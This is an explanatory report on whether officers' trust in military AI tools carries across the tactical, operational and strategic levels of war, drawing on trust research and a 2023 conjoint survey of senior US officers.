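# Whether officers' trust in military AI carries across tactical, operational and strategic levels

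## The levels of war and the AI tools used at each

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, draft campaign plans and, so far mostly in experiments, analyse crises for national leaders. Suppose an officer spends two years using a targeting tool that marks vehicles and buildings on satellite images. The officer checks the marks against other intelligence, and most of them prove correct. The officer comes to trust the tool, meaning that they use it believing it will perform as expected, even where failure could have serious consequences. Several promotions later, the same officer joins a staff that advises a government at war. A similar tool, perhaps from the same company, now estimates how the enemy would respond to an attack on its oil ports, and ranks that attack above the other options. How far will the officer trust this second tool, and why?

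Researchers usually study soldiers' trust in AI in a single setting, such as a target-identification exercise or an imagined crisis. Findings from one setting can guide training and policy in the other only if trust works in much the same way in both. Otherwise, an army that studies how its captains treat a targeting tool will learn little about how its generals will treat a tool used in decisions about war and peace.

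### Three levels, and four meanings of "level"

NATO's senior manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), sorts military activity into tactical, operational and strategic levels. This edition is still the reference, since NATO's planning manual, *AJP-5*, follows it.

At the tactical level, units plan and fight battles and engagements. Whether to fire on a missile launcher a drone has just found is a tactical decision. At the operational level, staffs plan campaigns, which are sets of operations that together serve a strategic objective. They decide the order of the fighting and who gets which resources. For example, a staff might have to choose whether to attack the enemy's air defences or its ports in the first week of a war. At the strategic level, political leaders and their most senior commanders set the aims of a war and decide whether to start, widen or stop it. In NATO, that means the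 North Atlantic Council, on which every member state sits, and under it the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has to match military means to the council's aims.

The boundaries between these levels are blurred. The U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* says that the Army's main operations manual now has four levels, because it splits the strategic level into a national and a theatre level (a theatre is a large region such as the Pacific), and that all four are conceptual, without fixed limits. According to LeFever's *Levels of Failure* (2020), the operational level entered American doctrine only in 1982, through an Army field manual. LeFever, a Marine Corps major, argues that nobody designed the three-level model to show how national policy connects to tactical action, and that it does so badly. NATO lets the size of the operational level vary with the campaign,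 and allows a headquarters that normally works at the tactical level to serve as the operational one.

People also use the word "level" for at least four different things: the size of the headquarters, from a battalion command post to a theatre command; the officer's rank; the kind of decision, from whether to hit a launcher to whether to end the war; and how far the effects reach. These four do not always rise together.

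The levels of war are less distinct in practice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The crew made a tactical decision in minutes, and its effects went far beyond any engagement at sea.

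The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides two more cases. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the targets of the first 24 hours included Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The strike on him was one engagement among many for whoever released the weapon, but the choice to kill a country's leader is strategic on any definition. On the same day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets. Iran's ambassador has since denounced American military AI before the UN Security Council, although nobody planned the school strike as a strategic act.

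A decision made at the strategic level can also have a direct effect that is only tactical. NATO notes that command of scarce or politically sensitive capabilities often stays at the strategic level, and that a nation's highest political leaders may control cyber and space tools themselves. A head of government could therefore approve an operation whose only direct effect is to blind one radar.

NATO defines the levels mainly by the kind of decision involved, so that is the safest meaning to use when the four meanings conflict. The distinction matters for evidence about trust because a survey of colonels, a survey about decisions to go to war and a study inside a theatre headquarters could all be described as research on "the strategic level", even though each would have measured something different.

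### Software that advises and weapons that act

Both tools in the opening case are decision support systems. Kahn and colleagues define these as algorithms that make calculations to solve complex problems or improve performance at a task, and that can suggest solutions for a human expert to accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote long decision trees by hand. Developers now train them on data instead.

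Wood and colleagues explain what the software does using Colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop", which divides decision-making into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. In the first two steps, the software sifts raw intelligence and assembles it into a picture of the situation. One model may recognise tanks in a video feed while another analyses intercepted radio traffic, and a large language model may turn the results into a briefing. In the third step, the software can generate, compare and rank courses of action, and a person then chooses one.

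An autonomous weapon also covers the fourth step and completes an engagement without human supervision. Some cases fall in between, such as the "last mile targeting" that Wood and colleagues discuss, in which a munition that loses contact with its human operator completes the final part of the attack alone. According to Hunder's *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, Ukraine uses AI for tasks ranging from flying drones at targets to helping plan combat operations.

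Some specialists call the two families "autonomy at rest" and "autonomy in motion". Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, uses the terms to contrast the war room with the battlefield, but the two distinctions do not match exactly. A targeting tool, for example, is at rest because it is software and moves nothing, yet it is used on the battlefield. An officer's distrust of a drone that fires by itself does not show whether the officer would distrust a program that lists targets for a human to approve. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. The same caution applies to trust, because comparing officers' trust in an armed drone with their trust in a war-room adviser changes the type of machine as well as the level of war.

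The distinction between advice and action can also blur when people have little time to reject the software's suggestions. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or more than one every 90 seconds. Many people work on targets in parallel, and planners presumably prepared many of them in advance, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. Still, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target.

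### Tools in use in 2026

The best-documented tool is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir. It is named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's first flagship AI project. The system combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and uses computer vision and other machine learning to identify possible targets. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to run targeting with twenty people. Kahn and colleagues compare their performance with that of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than two thousand support staff.

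In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to give it a long-term place in the budget. By then US forces were already using it heavily in the war in Iran. In the opinion piece *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) writes that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. O'Connor gives a similar figure of 13,000 targets in the first month. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

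The case for Maven's speed is strong, but its accuracy is harder to judge from outside. Press reports have attributed the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, that an investigation of the earliest American trials of AI targeting, in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm to civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that nobody can tell whether the tools improve matters unless someone assesses the effects of AI-supported operations afterwards. An officer could therefore have long experience of such a tool's speed but very little of its error rate.

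Other armed forces have their own versions. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukrainian forces use Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and derive recommendations from it. The next step in the United States is "agentic" software, which carries out a chain of tasks with little prompting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such project and continuing concerns about such agents' power and governance.

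For campaign staffs, the leading example is Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit that has put Scale AI's planning agents into the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of coverage in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, the agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, where specialists traditionally need weeks of coding. A staff can then test its plan against more possible enemy responses. The digest also mentions a test by an unnamed defence research organisation, in which planning teams finished their mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups and produced work of equal or better quality.

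That figure is for mission analysis only, an early stage of planning in which the staff works out what its orders require. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the company's eBook, presents it as a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time", which is a much bigger claim. Neither version shows that the resulting plans would work better against a real enemy.

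Much of the other AI at this level deals with supply and movement. The US Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). During the Iran war, technical experts sat with the operators of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, and prototyped dozens of applications (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). An officer who learns to trust a tool of this kind is trusting a forecast about fuel or ships, and the first sign of failure is likely to be cargo in the wrong port.

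Little public information exists about the AI tools used at the strategic level. Lushenko writes that American political and military officials have experimented with AI during strategic deliberations. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes three ways AI could contribute to a decision to go to war, in ascending order of difficulty. It could detect enemy vehicles in an image, as a junior analyst would; find patterns in enemy movements or communications, as a trained analyst would; or use a broad range of data to offer likely scenarios, perhaps with recommended courses of action, as a senior analyst would. The paper works through a hypothetical example in which a military adds an off-the-shelf large language model to its decision-making process.

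The officer's role also changes at this level. Civilian leaders usually decide whether to go to war, with advice from soldiers, intelligence analysts and lawyers, so an officer who uses AI here is generally an adviser who decides whether to pass on the software's output. Yet Müller and colleagues point out that many international frameworks for military AI do not distinguish between using AI to decide on war and using it to fight one.

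The same platform can be used at several levels. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the Pentagon had signed a five-year contract that year to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that direct American forces by region or function. A sergeant who checks one building and a general who follows a campaign may now use the same system. The basic skill carries over as well, since detecting vehicles in an image is both a task Maven performs daily and the first rung on Müller and colleagues' ladder.

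The information users need differs much more. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on in late November. Feldstein's criticism is that these systems generate targets but do not assess whether more and faster strikes bring victory closer.

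Lushenko surveyed senior US officers about AI in strategic-level deliberations and writes that their attitudes of trust are "likely scalable in terms of tactics, campaign planning, and strategy". If so, senior officers may consider the same factors when deciding whether to trust AI at any of the three levels.

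## What trust is, and five ways it could carry across levels

"Likely scalable" could mean several things, partly because people use "trust" in several ways. An officer may follow a tool's advice, approve of the army buying it, accept its test results, or willingly stake a decision on it, and may do any one of these without the others.

Much of the research on trust in machines starts from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review in which the engineers Lee and See drew on studies of trust between people. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn, de Visser and colleagues point out that a user doesn't need trust where failure is impossible or harmless, because the user then has certainty or control.

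Lee and See define trust as an attitude. A person's beliefs about a system (it found eighteen of the last twenty launchers) shape their attitude towards it, which shapes their intention to use it. Whether they then act on that intention depends on circumstances. Other researchers define trust as the intention, a willingness to be vulnerable, and a few define it as the act itself. A workable definition for military tools is willingness to use a system in the belief that it will perform as expected, when failure would have serious consequences. This definition combines the attitude and the intention but leaves out the act.

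Lushenko defines trust as the "decision to use" a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. Read literally, this definition makes trust an act, but he measured an attitude, using a rating. He adds that some scholars call this "calibrated trust". Lee and See use that term differently, for trust that matches what the system can do. Trust that fits Lushenko's definition can fail to meet theirs, because a perception of reliability can be wrong.

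Some philosophers object to talk of trusting machines, because a machine has no motives and so cannot betray anyone. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper on military command for the British think tank RUSI, still applies the word to machines, but requires only that people have expectations about the system's behaviour. It also notes that people who trust a mature AI system are probably trusting its provider as well as the software, so an officer who trusts Maven may partly be trusting Palantir.

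### Trust and its neighbours

Suppose a major runs the targeting cell of a brigade fighting in a city. The brigade commander orders the cell to work from a new AI tool's target list. The major doubts the list because the tool has twice marked a bus as a troop carrier, but obeys and passes the targets on. The major relies on the tool without trusting it. Reliance is what a person does with a system's advice, whether that is following, checking or ignoring it.

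The major also tells a visiting general that the army should buy more copies, because the enemy has a similar tool and the next version will probably be better. This is support, which means approval of a system's adoption. The major can sincerely support adoption while distrusting the current version.

Confidence is harder to separate from trust, because writers draw the line in different places. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) treat trust as an active choice to believe in a particular actor, often because of knowledge or shared experience. They say confidence comes from laws, norms and benchmarks, and may involve no choice. Balis and O'Neill mention two other distinctions: one reserves "trust" for cases involving moral integrity, and the other treats confidence as a judgement about a single event. On Horowitz and Kahn's version, the major might well have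 confidence in the tool, because government testers found that it identifies vehicles correctly nine times in ten and the major believes them. But the major still wouldn't choose to rely on it for a strike in a street full of buses.

A tool's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs its task. Suppose this tool is right about vehicles in the city 95 per cent of the time, more often than the major's own analysts. Then it deserves more trust than the major gives it, and the commander's order has improved the brigade's targeting despite the major's opinion.

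People can also trust a tool without using it. Lee and See give the example of operators who intend to use the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Studies of real users find similar gaps between trust and reliance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed earlier research and found that the correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it was quite low on average. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI's competence but relied on it heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A duty officer on a night shift could also have no alternative. In military aviation, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025),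 a US Army laboratory report, still described the match between self-reported trust and actual use as unclear.

The gap between support and trust looks smaller. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, asked 1,008 American adults about hypothetical uses of AI, from surgery to armed drones. (Lushenko was a co-author.) On a scale from 0 to 1, support exceeded trust by about 0.05 in every field, and by 0.054 for armed drones. That is about a fifth of a step on the survey's five-point scale. A second experiment linked people's attitudes to four beliefs: that others will get ahead, that the benefits exceed the risks, that AI is an efficient substitute for people, and that proper safeguards will come later. The major's speech to the general drew on the first belief and something close to the last.

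### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can miss the truth about a system in more than one way, and Lee and See supply the standard vocabulary.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. When trust exceeds capability, people tend to misuse the system. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, people tend to reject a good system, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

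Resolution is how finely trust tracks changes in capability. It is poor if, for example, jamming cuts a targeting tool's accuracy from 95 per cent to 60 and an officer's trust slips only from 80 to 75 on a 100-point scale. Good calibration on average can hide poor resolution. If the tool is 95 per cent accurate on half the days and 60 per cent accurate on the rest, an officer whose trust stays at 78 is almost exactly right on average but off by 17 or 18 points every day.

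Specificity concerns what trust attaches to. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts or distrusts each function of a system separately, and low when they have one attitude to the whole system. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, which is high when trust follows changes from moment to moment. If the enemy puts out decoys at noon, the officer's trust should drop that afternoon, even if the tool's record over the past year is excellent.

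Functional specificity affects whether trust carries across the levels of war. An officer who has a single attitude to a platform, and has learned to trust its vehicle detection, will probably trust its ranking of campaign options too, since both appear on the same screen. An officer who judges each function separately will treat the ranking as new and unproven. Lee and See recommend high specificity as a protection against misuse, but it also makes trust less likely to carry from one level to another, so training officers well could reduce carry-over.

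Lee and See also sort the information that trust rests on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. An officer in a targeting cell may see performance every day, as strikes show whether the tool marked targets correctly. An adviser whose tool forecasts an enemy government's reactions may see only one outcome in a year, and have to rely on process and purpose instead. Lee and See report that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several of these bases, but volatile when it rests on just one. A long record of hits is therefore a less secure basis for trust than it seems if the officer doesn't know how the tool gets them.

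### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In research on AI advice, automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means following it less than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn use the terms in roughly these senses. Some researchers use "algorithm aversion" more narrowly. In *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, it means preferring human judgement after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, even though the algorithm does better than humans on average. The major who cannot forget the two buses fits both senses.

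Horowitz and Kahn's military example of automation bias comes from 2003, when failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisation's practice was to default to the automated settings. The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite error when they rejected a correct identification. A single incident can't establish a bias in either direction, because a bias is a tendency. Finding one takes many decisions and a known rate of error.

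Both terms depend on how an officer's behaviour compares with the tool's accuracy, so neither simply means high or low trust. An officer who accepts every recommendation from a tool that is never wrong has no automation bias. One officer may also make both errors, for example by accepting too much from a targeting tool and too little from a planning tool.

### How researchers measure trust

Kohn and colleagues counted thirty measures of trust in automation. They fall into three types: questionnaires, records of behaviour, and physiological readings such as brain activity. Automation researchers have so far made little use of physiological readings.

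The quickest method is a single rating. Lushenko's officers rated their trust from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Such questions take seconds, so researchers can repeat them as they change the description of the system. Kohn and colleagues found that self-made scales, often with only one question, were the most common measure. They note that one item from a well-tested scale often predicts outcomes as well as the whole scale, but many researchers write their own question and never test it.

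A single trust rating doesn't record the reason behind it. Two officers may both answer 4, one thinking about accuracy and the other about who takes the blame for a mistake. This is a particular problem when comparing levels. If captains take "trust" to mean that the tool finds the right vehicles, and generals take it to mean that the tool won't draw the country into a wider war, we would learn very little from equal averages.

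Longer scales cover several aspects of trust. The most widely used, the Trust in Automation Scale, has twelve statements such as "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive". McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested it on modern AI. In their first study, 270 American participants each read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 out of 7 when it performed well and 2.66 when it didn't, so scores respond to what people learn about a system. Scores also predicted whether participants intended to use the product, but nobody in the study used one, so it didn't test whether scores predict actual reliance. The answers also fell into two clusters, roughly trust and distrust, which a single total score combines. McGrath and colleagues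 also produced a three-statement version for studies that measure trust repeatedly.

Civilian trust scales don't suit weapons well. One of the twelve statements is "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome", and agreeing with it lowers the trust score. A soldier who trusts a missile to hit its target ought to agree, and would get a lower trust score for doing so.

US Army researchers ran into this general problem when they tried to measure soldiers' trust in AI. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) judged that existing questionnaires missed what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle, so they wrote their own with help from experienced soldiers. It asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. The team collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including mock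 battles and live firing. In the answers from three of these events, the questions did not group together as questions about trust should, and answers to one group of positively worded questions went in the opposite direction from what was expected. The researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, which they attributed partly to confusing questions.

Even a successful version would be hard to use above the tactical level, because a question about covering fire makes no sense to someone advising a cabinet. Researchers who want to compare levels can use general questions, which may miss what officers at each level care about, or tailored ones, whose scores are hard to compare.

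The alternative is to watch what people do. Horowitz and Kahn gave people an aircraft-identification task and checked whether they would switch their answers after advice from a human or an AI. Other researchers record how often users double-check the machine, how long they take to decide, or whether they hand the task over entirely. These measures don't depend on people knowing their own minds, but they also pick up influences other than trust. Kohn and colleagues warn that a busy operator may accept advice for lack of time, and that people rely on themselves when the risk is high. Self-confidence matters too, because operators tend to rely on a machine when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job. In an armed force, orders also affect what people do, as they did in the major's case.

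The simplest behavioural measure, the rate of agreement, can badly mislead. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. One officer accepts exactly those 80. Another also accepts 80 but cannot tell good advice from bad, so accepts about 64 correct recommendations and 16 wrong ones. Both officers have the same agreement rate. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that researchers should count separately how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance). They found only 22 studies that met their criteria for doing so, and 20 of those used novices.

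Counting errors this way requires a right answer. An image either contains a launcher or doesn't, but people may dispute for decades whether a government should have struck an oil port, and nobody can rerun the war without the strike. Over-reliance is therefore much harder to measure for strategic advice than for a targeting tool, even in principle. An exercise with a scripted enemy provides answers to score against, but their accuracy depends on the quality of the script.

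These gaps are a reason to use several measures together. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment on AI explanations in which participants flagged errors in the machine's reasoning, said whether they agreed with its verdict, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Lushenko used only a trust rating, which can show how officers' attitudes shift when the description of a tool changes, but not whether they would follow the tool or whether they would be right to do so.

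### Five things "scalable" could mean

The claim that trust scales across the tactical, operational and strategic levels could be any of these:

1. Same factors: whatever raises or lowers trust at one level also does so at the others. A factor is any feature of the system, its use, its results or its oversight that affects trust.
2. Same weights: each factor matters equally at every level.
3. Same amount: officers' average trust is equal at every level.
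4. Carry-over: trust that an officer gains at one level raises that officer's trust at another.
5. Justified carry-over: the officer has good reason to let it do so.

Lushenko writes that "attitudes of trust are likely scalable" and explains that senior officers may draw on common factors, which fits "same factors" best. He also accepts that AI poses different problems at each level, such as too much trust in AI for decisions to kill and the danger of escalation in a crisis, so it would be unfair to read him as claiming equal weights or equal trust. But without the explanation, a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that a general will trust an AI strategic adviser as much as a captain trusts an AI targeting tool.

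Research on trust between people shows that even "same factors" does not always hold. Lee and See cite a study in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and just they felt it was. In other work they cite, the factors differed in weight, with consistency and openness mattering more for trust in peers than for trust in bosses or subordinates.

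### A simple model

A small equation makes the first three claims precise:

$$\text{trust}_L = a_L + \sum_k b_{kL} \times \text{factor}_k$$

Here $L$ is the level of war, defined by the kind of decision the tool serves. The baseline $a_L$ is officers' trust at that level when every factor is zero. Each weight $b_{kL}$ is how much trust changes at level $L$ when factor $k$ goes from zero to one. A conjoint experiment, which shows each respondent several descriptions with randomly varied features, can estimate such weights.

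"Same factors" requires that each weight be zero at all three levels or non-zero at all three. Its sign should also stay the same, since a feature that raises captains' trust but lowers generals' is not really a shared basis for trust. "Same weights" requires that $b_{kL}$ be equal across levels for every factor, which also guarantees "same factors". "Same amount" requires that the whole right-hand side have the same average at every level. That average depends on the baseline, the weights and the tools officers encounter. If strategic tools are less precise than tactical ones, average trust can differ even though the equation is identical.

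In an invented example, a tool is either highly or moderately precise, and a human either supervises it or does not. Trust ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Tactical | Operational | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Weight of high precision | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Weight of human oversight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Trust in a precise tool without oversight | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
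| Trust in a less precise tool with oversight | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average over all four possible tools | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Precision and oversight raise trust at every level, so the "same factors" claim holds, but the other two fail. An army that can afford only one improvement at each level, and wants officers to trust the result, should buy precision for its targeting cells and oversight for its strategic staffs. If it had studied only its captains, it would buy precision for everyone. That would raise trust in the strategic tool from 0.20 to 0.30, while oversight would have raised it to 0.50.

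Equal amounts of trust don't imply equal weights either. If the strategic baseline were 0.40 instead of 0.20, average trust would be 0.60 at both the tactical and strategic levels, but officers at the two levels would still disagree about which tool deserved trust.

Kreps and colleagues' survey provides a real pair of equations like these, though for support and trust rather than for two levels. On the five-point scale, the baseline was 3.27 for support and 3.10 for trust. Raising a system's accuracy from 85 to 99 per cent added 0.39 to support and 0.37 to trust, while full autonomy lowered them by 0.13 and 0.11. Because the weights are close but the baselines differ, the results show that two attitudes can respond to the same features in nearly the same way while one stays consistently lower.

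The model is crude because it adds up the factors separately, whereas an officer might care about oversight only when the tool can kill someone. The weight of oversight would then depend on the mix of tools in each study, and a difference between two studies might reflect that mix rather than the level of war.

The equation does not include an officer's history, so none of the first three claims implies carry-over. All three would hold perfectly if the tactical column applied at every level and every level had the same mix of tools. Even then, an officer might start work with a supervised targeting tool, assume it is only moderately precise, and trust it at 0.50. After two years the officer knows that it is highly precise, and trust has risen to 0.80. The officer then moves to a strategic staff and meets a different supervised tool whose precision nobody has established. If the officer again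 assumes moderate precision, the equation gives 0.50, the same as for a colleague who has never seen a targeting tool, so the trust gained with the first tool has not carried over.

To represent carry-over, the strategic equation would need another term, a positive number multiplied by the trust the officer gained at the tactical level. One could derive such a term by assuming that a tool's record is a factor at every level and that officers count successes in targeting as part of a strategic tool's record. The second assumption is an extra claim about how officers think, and testing it requires experiments on trust transfer. Carry-over could also occur even if the first three claims are all false. For example, an officer who has come to like one company's targeting software may be more willing to trust its strategic software, whatever factors other strategic advisers use.

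Whether officers are justified in carrying trust across levels depends on the machines and their tasks. Suppose a platform identifies vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 but predicts an enemy government's response no better than chance. Officers could consider the same factors and give them the same weights at every level, trust the platform equally at each, and carry their trust from one level to the next, but they would still be wrong to trust its predictions. If a strategic warning staff used the platform only to count vehicles near a border, in similar terrain and with similar images, the platform's tactical record would be good evidence of its reliability, and an officer who ignored that record out of caution would also be making a mistake.

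## What shaped senior US officers' trust in the 2023 conjoint experiment

Lushenko's claim that trust is "likely scalable" starts from a single survey experiment. In October 2023 he, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, asked officers studying there and at the Naval War College how much they would trust various hypothetical AI systems. In terms of the equation above, he estimated one column of weights, for one group of officers and one kind of scenario.

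The war colleges teach the officers who will supply the United States with its next generals and admirals. Most of the respondents were between 36 and 55, and many had served for decades. Lushenko considers them a hard test for AI, because older officers in a cautious organisation might distrust it from the start. He reports nearly 100 "high-quality responses" and more than 800 ratings in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

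The experiment had little earlier evidence to build on. The closest American precedent was a study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, which found that the soldiers who coordinate air support for ground troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when troops were under fire. Some drone operators disputed the finding. Surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers had covered AI, but they measured attitudes without testing what caused them.

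### The scenario and its nine features

Each officer read about "a large war involving the United States" in which the Army's forces "adopt a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary" (an enemy of similar strength). The officer then read a list of how the Army used the technology and what happened as a result, and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next description. In his article, Lushenko presents the subject as AI in strategic-level deliberations, while in his Modern War Institute account he writes of partnering with machines on the battlefield.

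Every officer rated nine of these descriptions, called profiles. Each profile had the same nine features, but a computer randomly chose the version of each feature.

| Feature | Baseline version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Aerial | Ground, space |
| Purpose | Strikes | Non-lethal missions, including intelligence collection, communications relay and protection |
| Precision | Moderate | Substantial, maximum |
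| Autonomy | Mixed-initiative (human and machine share control) | Manual, full |
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | 20–22, 200–220 and higher |
| Soldiers saved | 0–2 | 20–22, 200–220 and higher |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium | Low, high |
| Regulation | None | Domestic, international |
| Other country using the technology | Saudi Arabia | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel |

One officer's comment puts the top of the range for civilian deaths at "1k–2k".

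An officer might first rate an unregulated aerial system that collects intelligence with maximum precision, operates under shared control, and is also used by Russia. The next profile might describe a ground system that carries out strikes on its own and kills 200 civilians. Each officer saw at most a handful of the many thousands of possible combinations, so the method pools all the officers' ratings.

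Lushenko's conjoint experiment inferred how much features such as precision matter to officers from how their ratings changed as the features changed. Asking them directly whether precision matters would have revealed little about how much, since nearly all of them would presumably have said yes. The design also makes it easier to answer honestly. An officer who cares more about winning than about international law can give a high rating to an unregulated system that contributes a lot to the mission, and nobody can tell which feature led to the rating. Lushenko expects social pressure to be strong in armed forces, where leaders set the tone on new technology.

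### How to read the estimates

Lushenko converted the 1-to-5 ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25 on the new one.

He then reported two kinds of number. One is the *marginal mean*, the average trust rating of all profiles that share a given level of a feature, whatever their other features. The marginal mean was 0.70 for maximum precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.59 for moderate precision. Because the computer assigned features at random, the maximum-precision profiles had roughly the same mix of missions, casualties and regulations as the rest, so precision itself is the most likely reason for their higher ratings.

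The *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, is the change in average trust when one feature switches from its baseline version to another and everything else varies as before. With this kind of randomisation, it is just the difference between two marginal means:

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{maximum precision}} = 0.70 - 0.59 = 0.11$$

Lushenko estimated these effects with a linear regression that accounted for likely similarities among each officer's nine ratings. Because the officers gave ratings, the AMCE is more accurately described as a change in the average rating, although he calls it a change in the probability of trust. An effect of 0.11 is a little under half a step on the five-point scale, and it doesn't mean that 11 more officers in every hundred came to trust the system.

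Every AMCE depends on its baseline. If Lushenko had compared maximum precision with substantial precision, the same data would have given an effect of 0.08. He chose aerial platforms as a baseline because drones are a leading use of AI, and strikes because they are the most disputed use. For contribution to the mission, he used medium as the baseline because he thought answers might cluster at the low and high ends. The effect he reports for a high contribution is therefore the gain from medium to high, and excludes any gain from low to medium.

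Effects are also hard to compare between features because civilian deaths ranged from almost none to hundreds or more, while precision ranged only from "moderate" to "maximum". If the survey had stopped at 22 deaths, it would probably have found a much smaller effect of civilian deaths. The results measure how much officers responded to these particular changes, so they can't establish that civilian deaths matter three times as much as precision in general.

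### What raised and lowered trust

These are the main effects before Lushenko added controls for the officers' characteristics and opinions. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the feature made no difference.

| Change from the baseline | Effect on trust (0–1) | In steps on the five-point scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: lowest to highest | −0.31 | −1.24 | below 0.001 |
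| Precision: moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.44 | below 0.001 |
| Autonomy: mixed-initiative to full | −0.09 | −0.36 | below 0.001 |
| Regulation: none to international | +0.09 | +0.36 | below 0.01 |
| Purpose: strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 | below 0.05 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +0.05 | +0.20 | below 0.05 |
| Purpose: strikes to protection | +0.05 | +0.20 | below 0.10 |

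Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Average trust was 0.47 for the deadliest systems, which implies about 0.78 for systems that killed at most two civilians. Saving soldiers raised trust, but by less. Systems that saved at most two soldiers averaged 0.58. Some officers explicitly weighed civilian deaths against soldiers saved, and one would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. But officers had less trust in systems that killed more than 20–22 civilians, however much those systems contributed to the mission.

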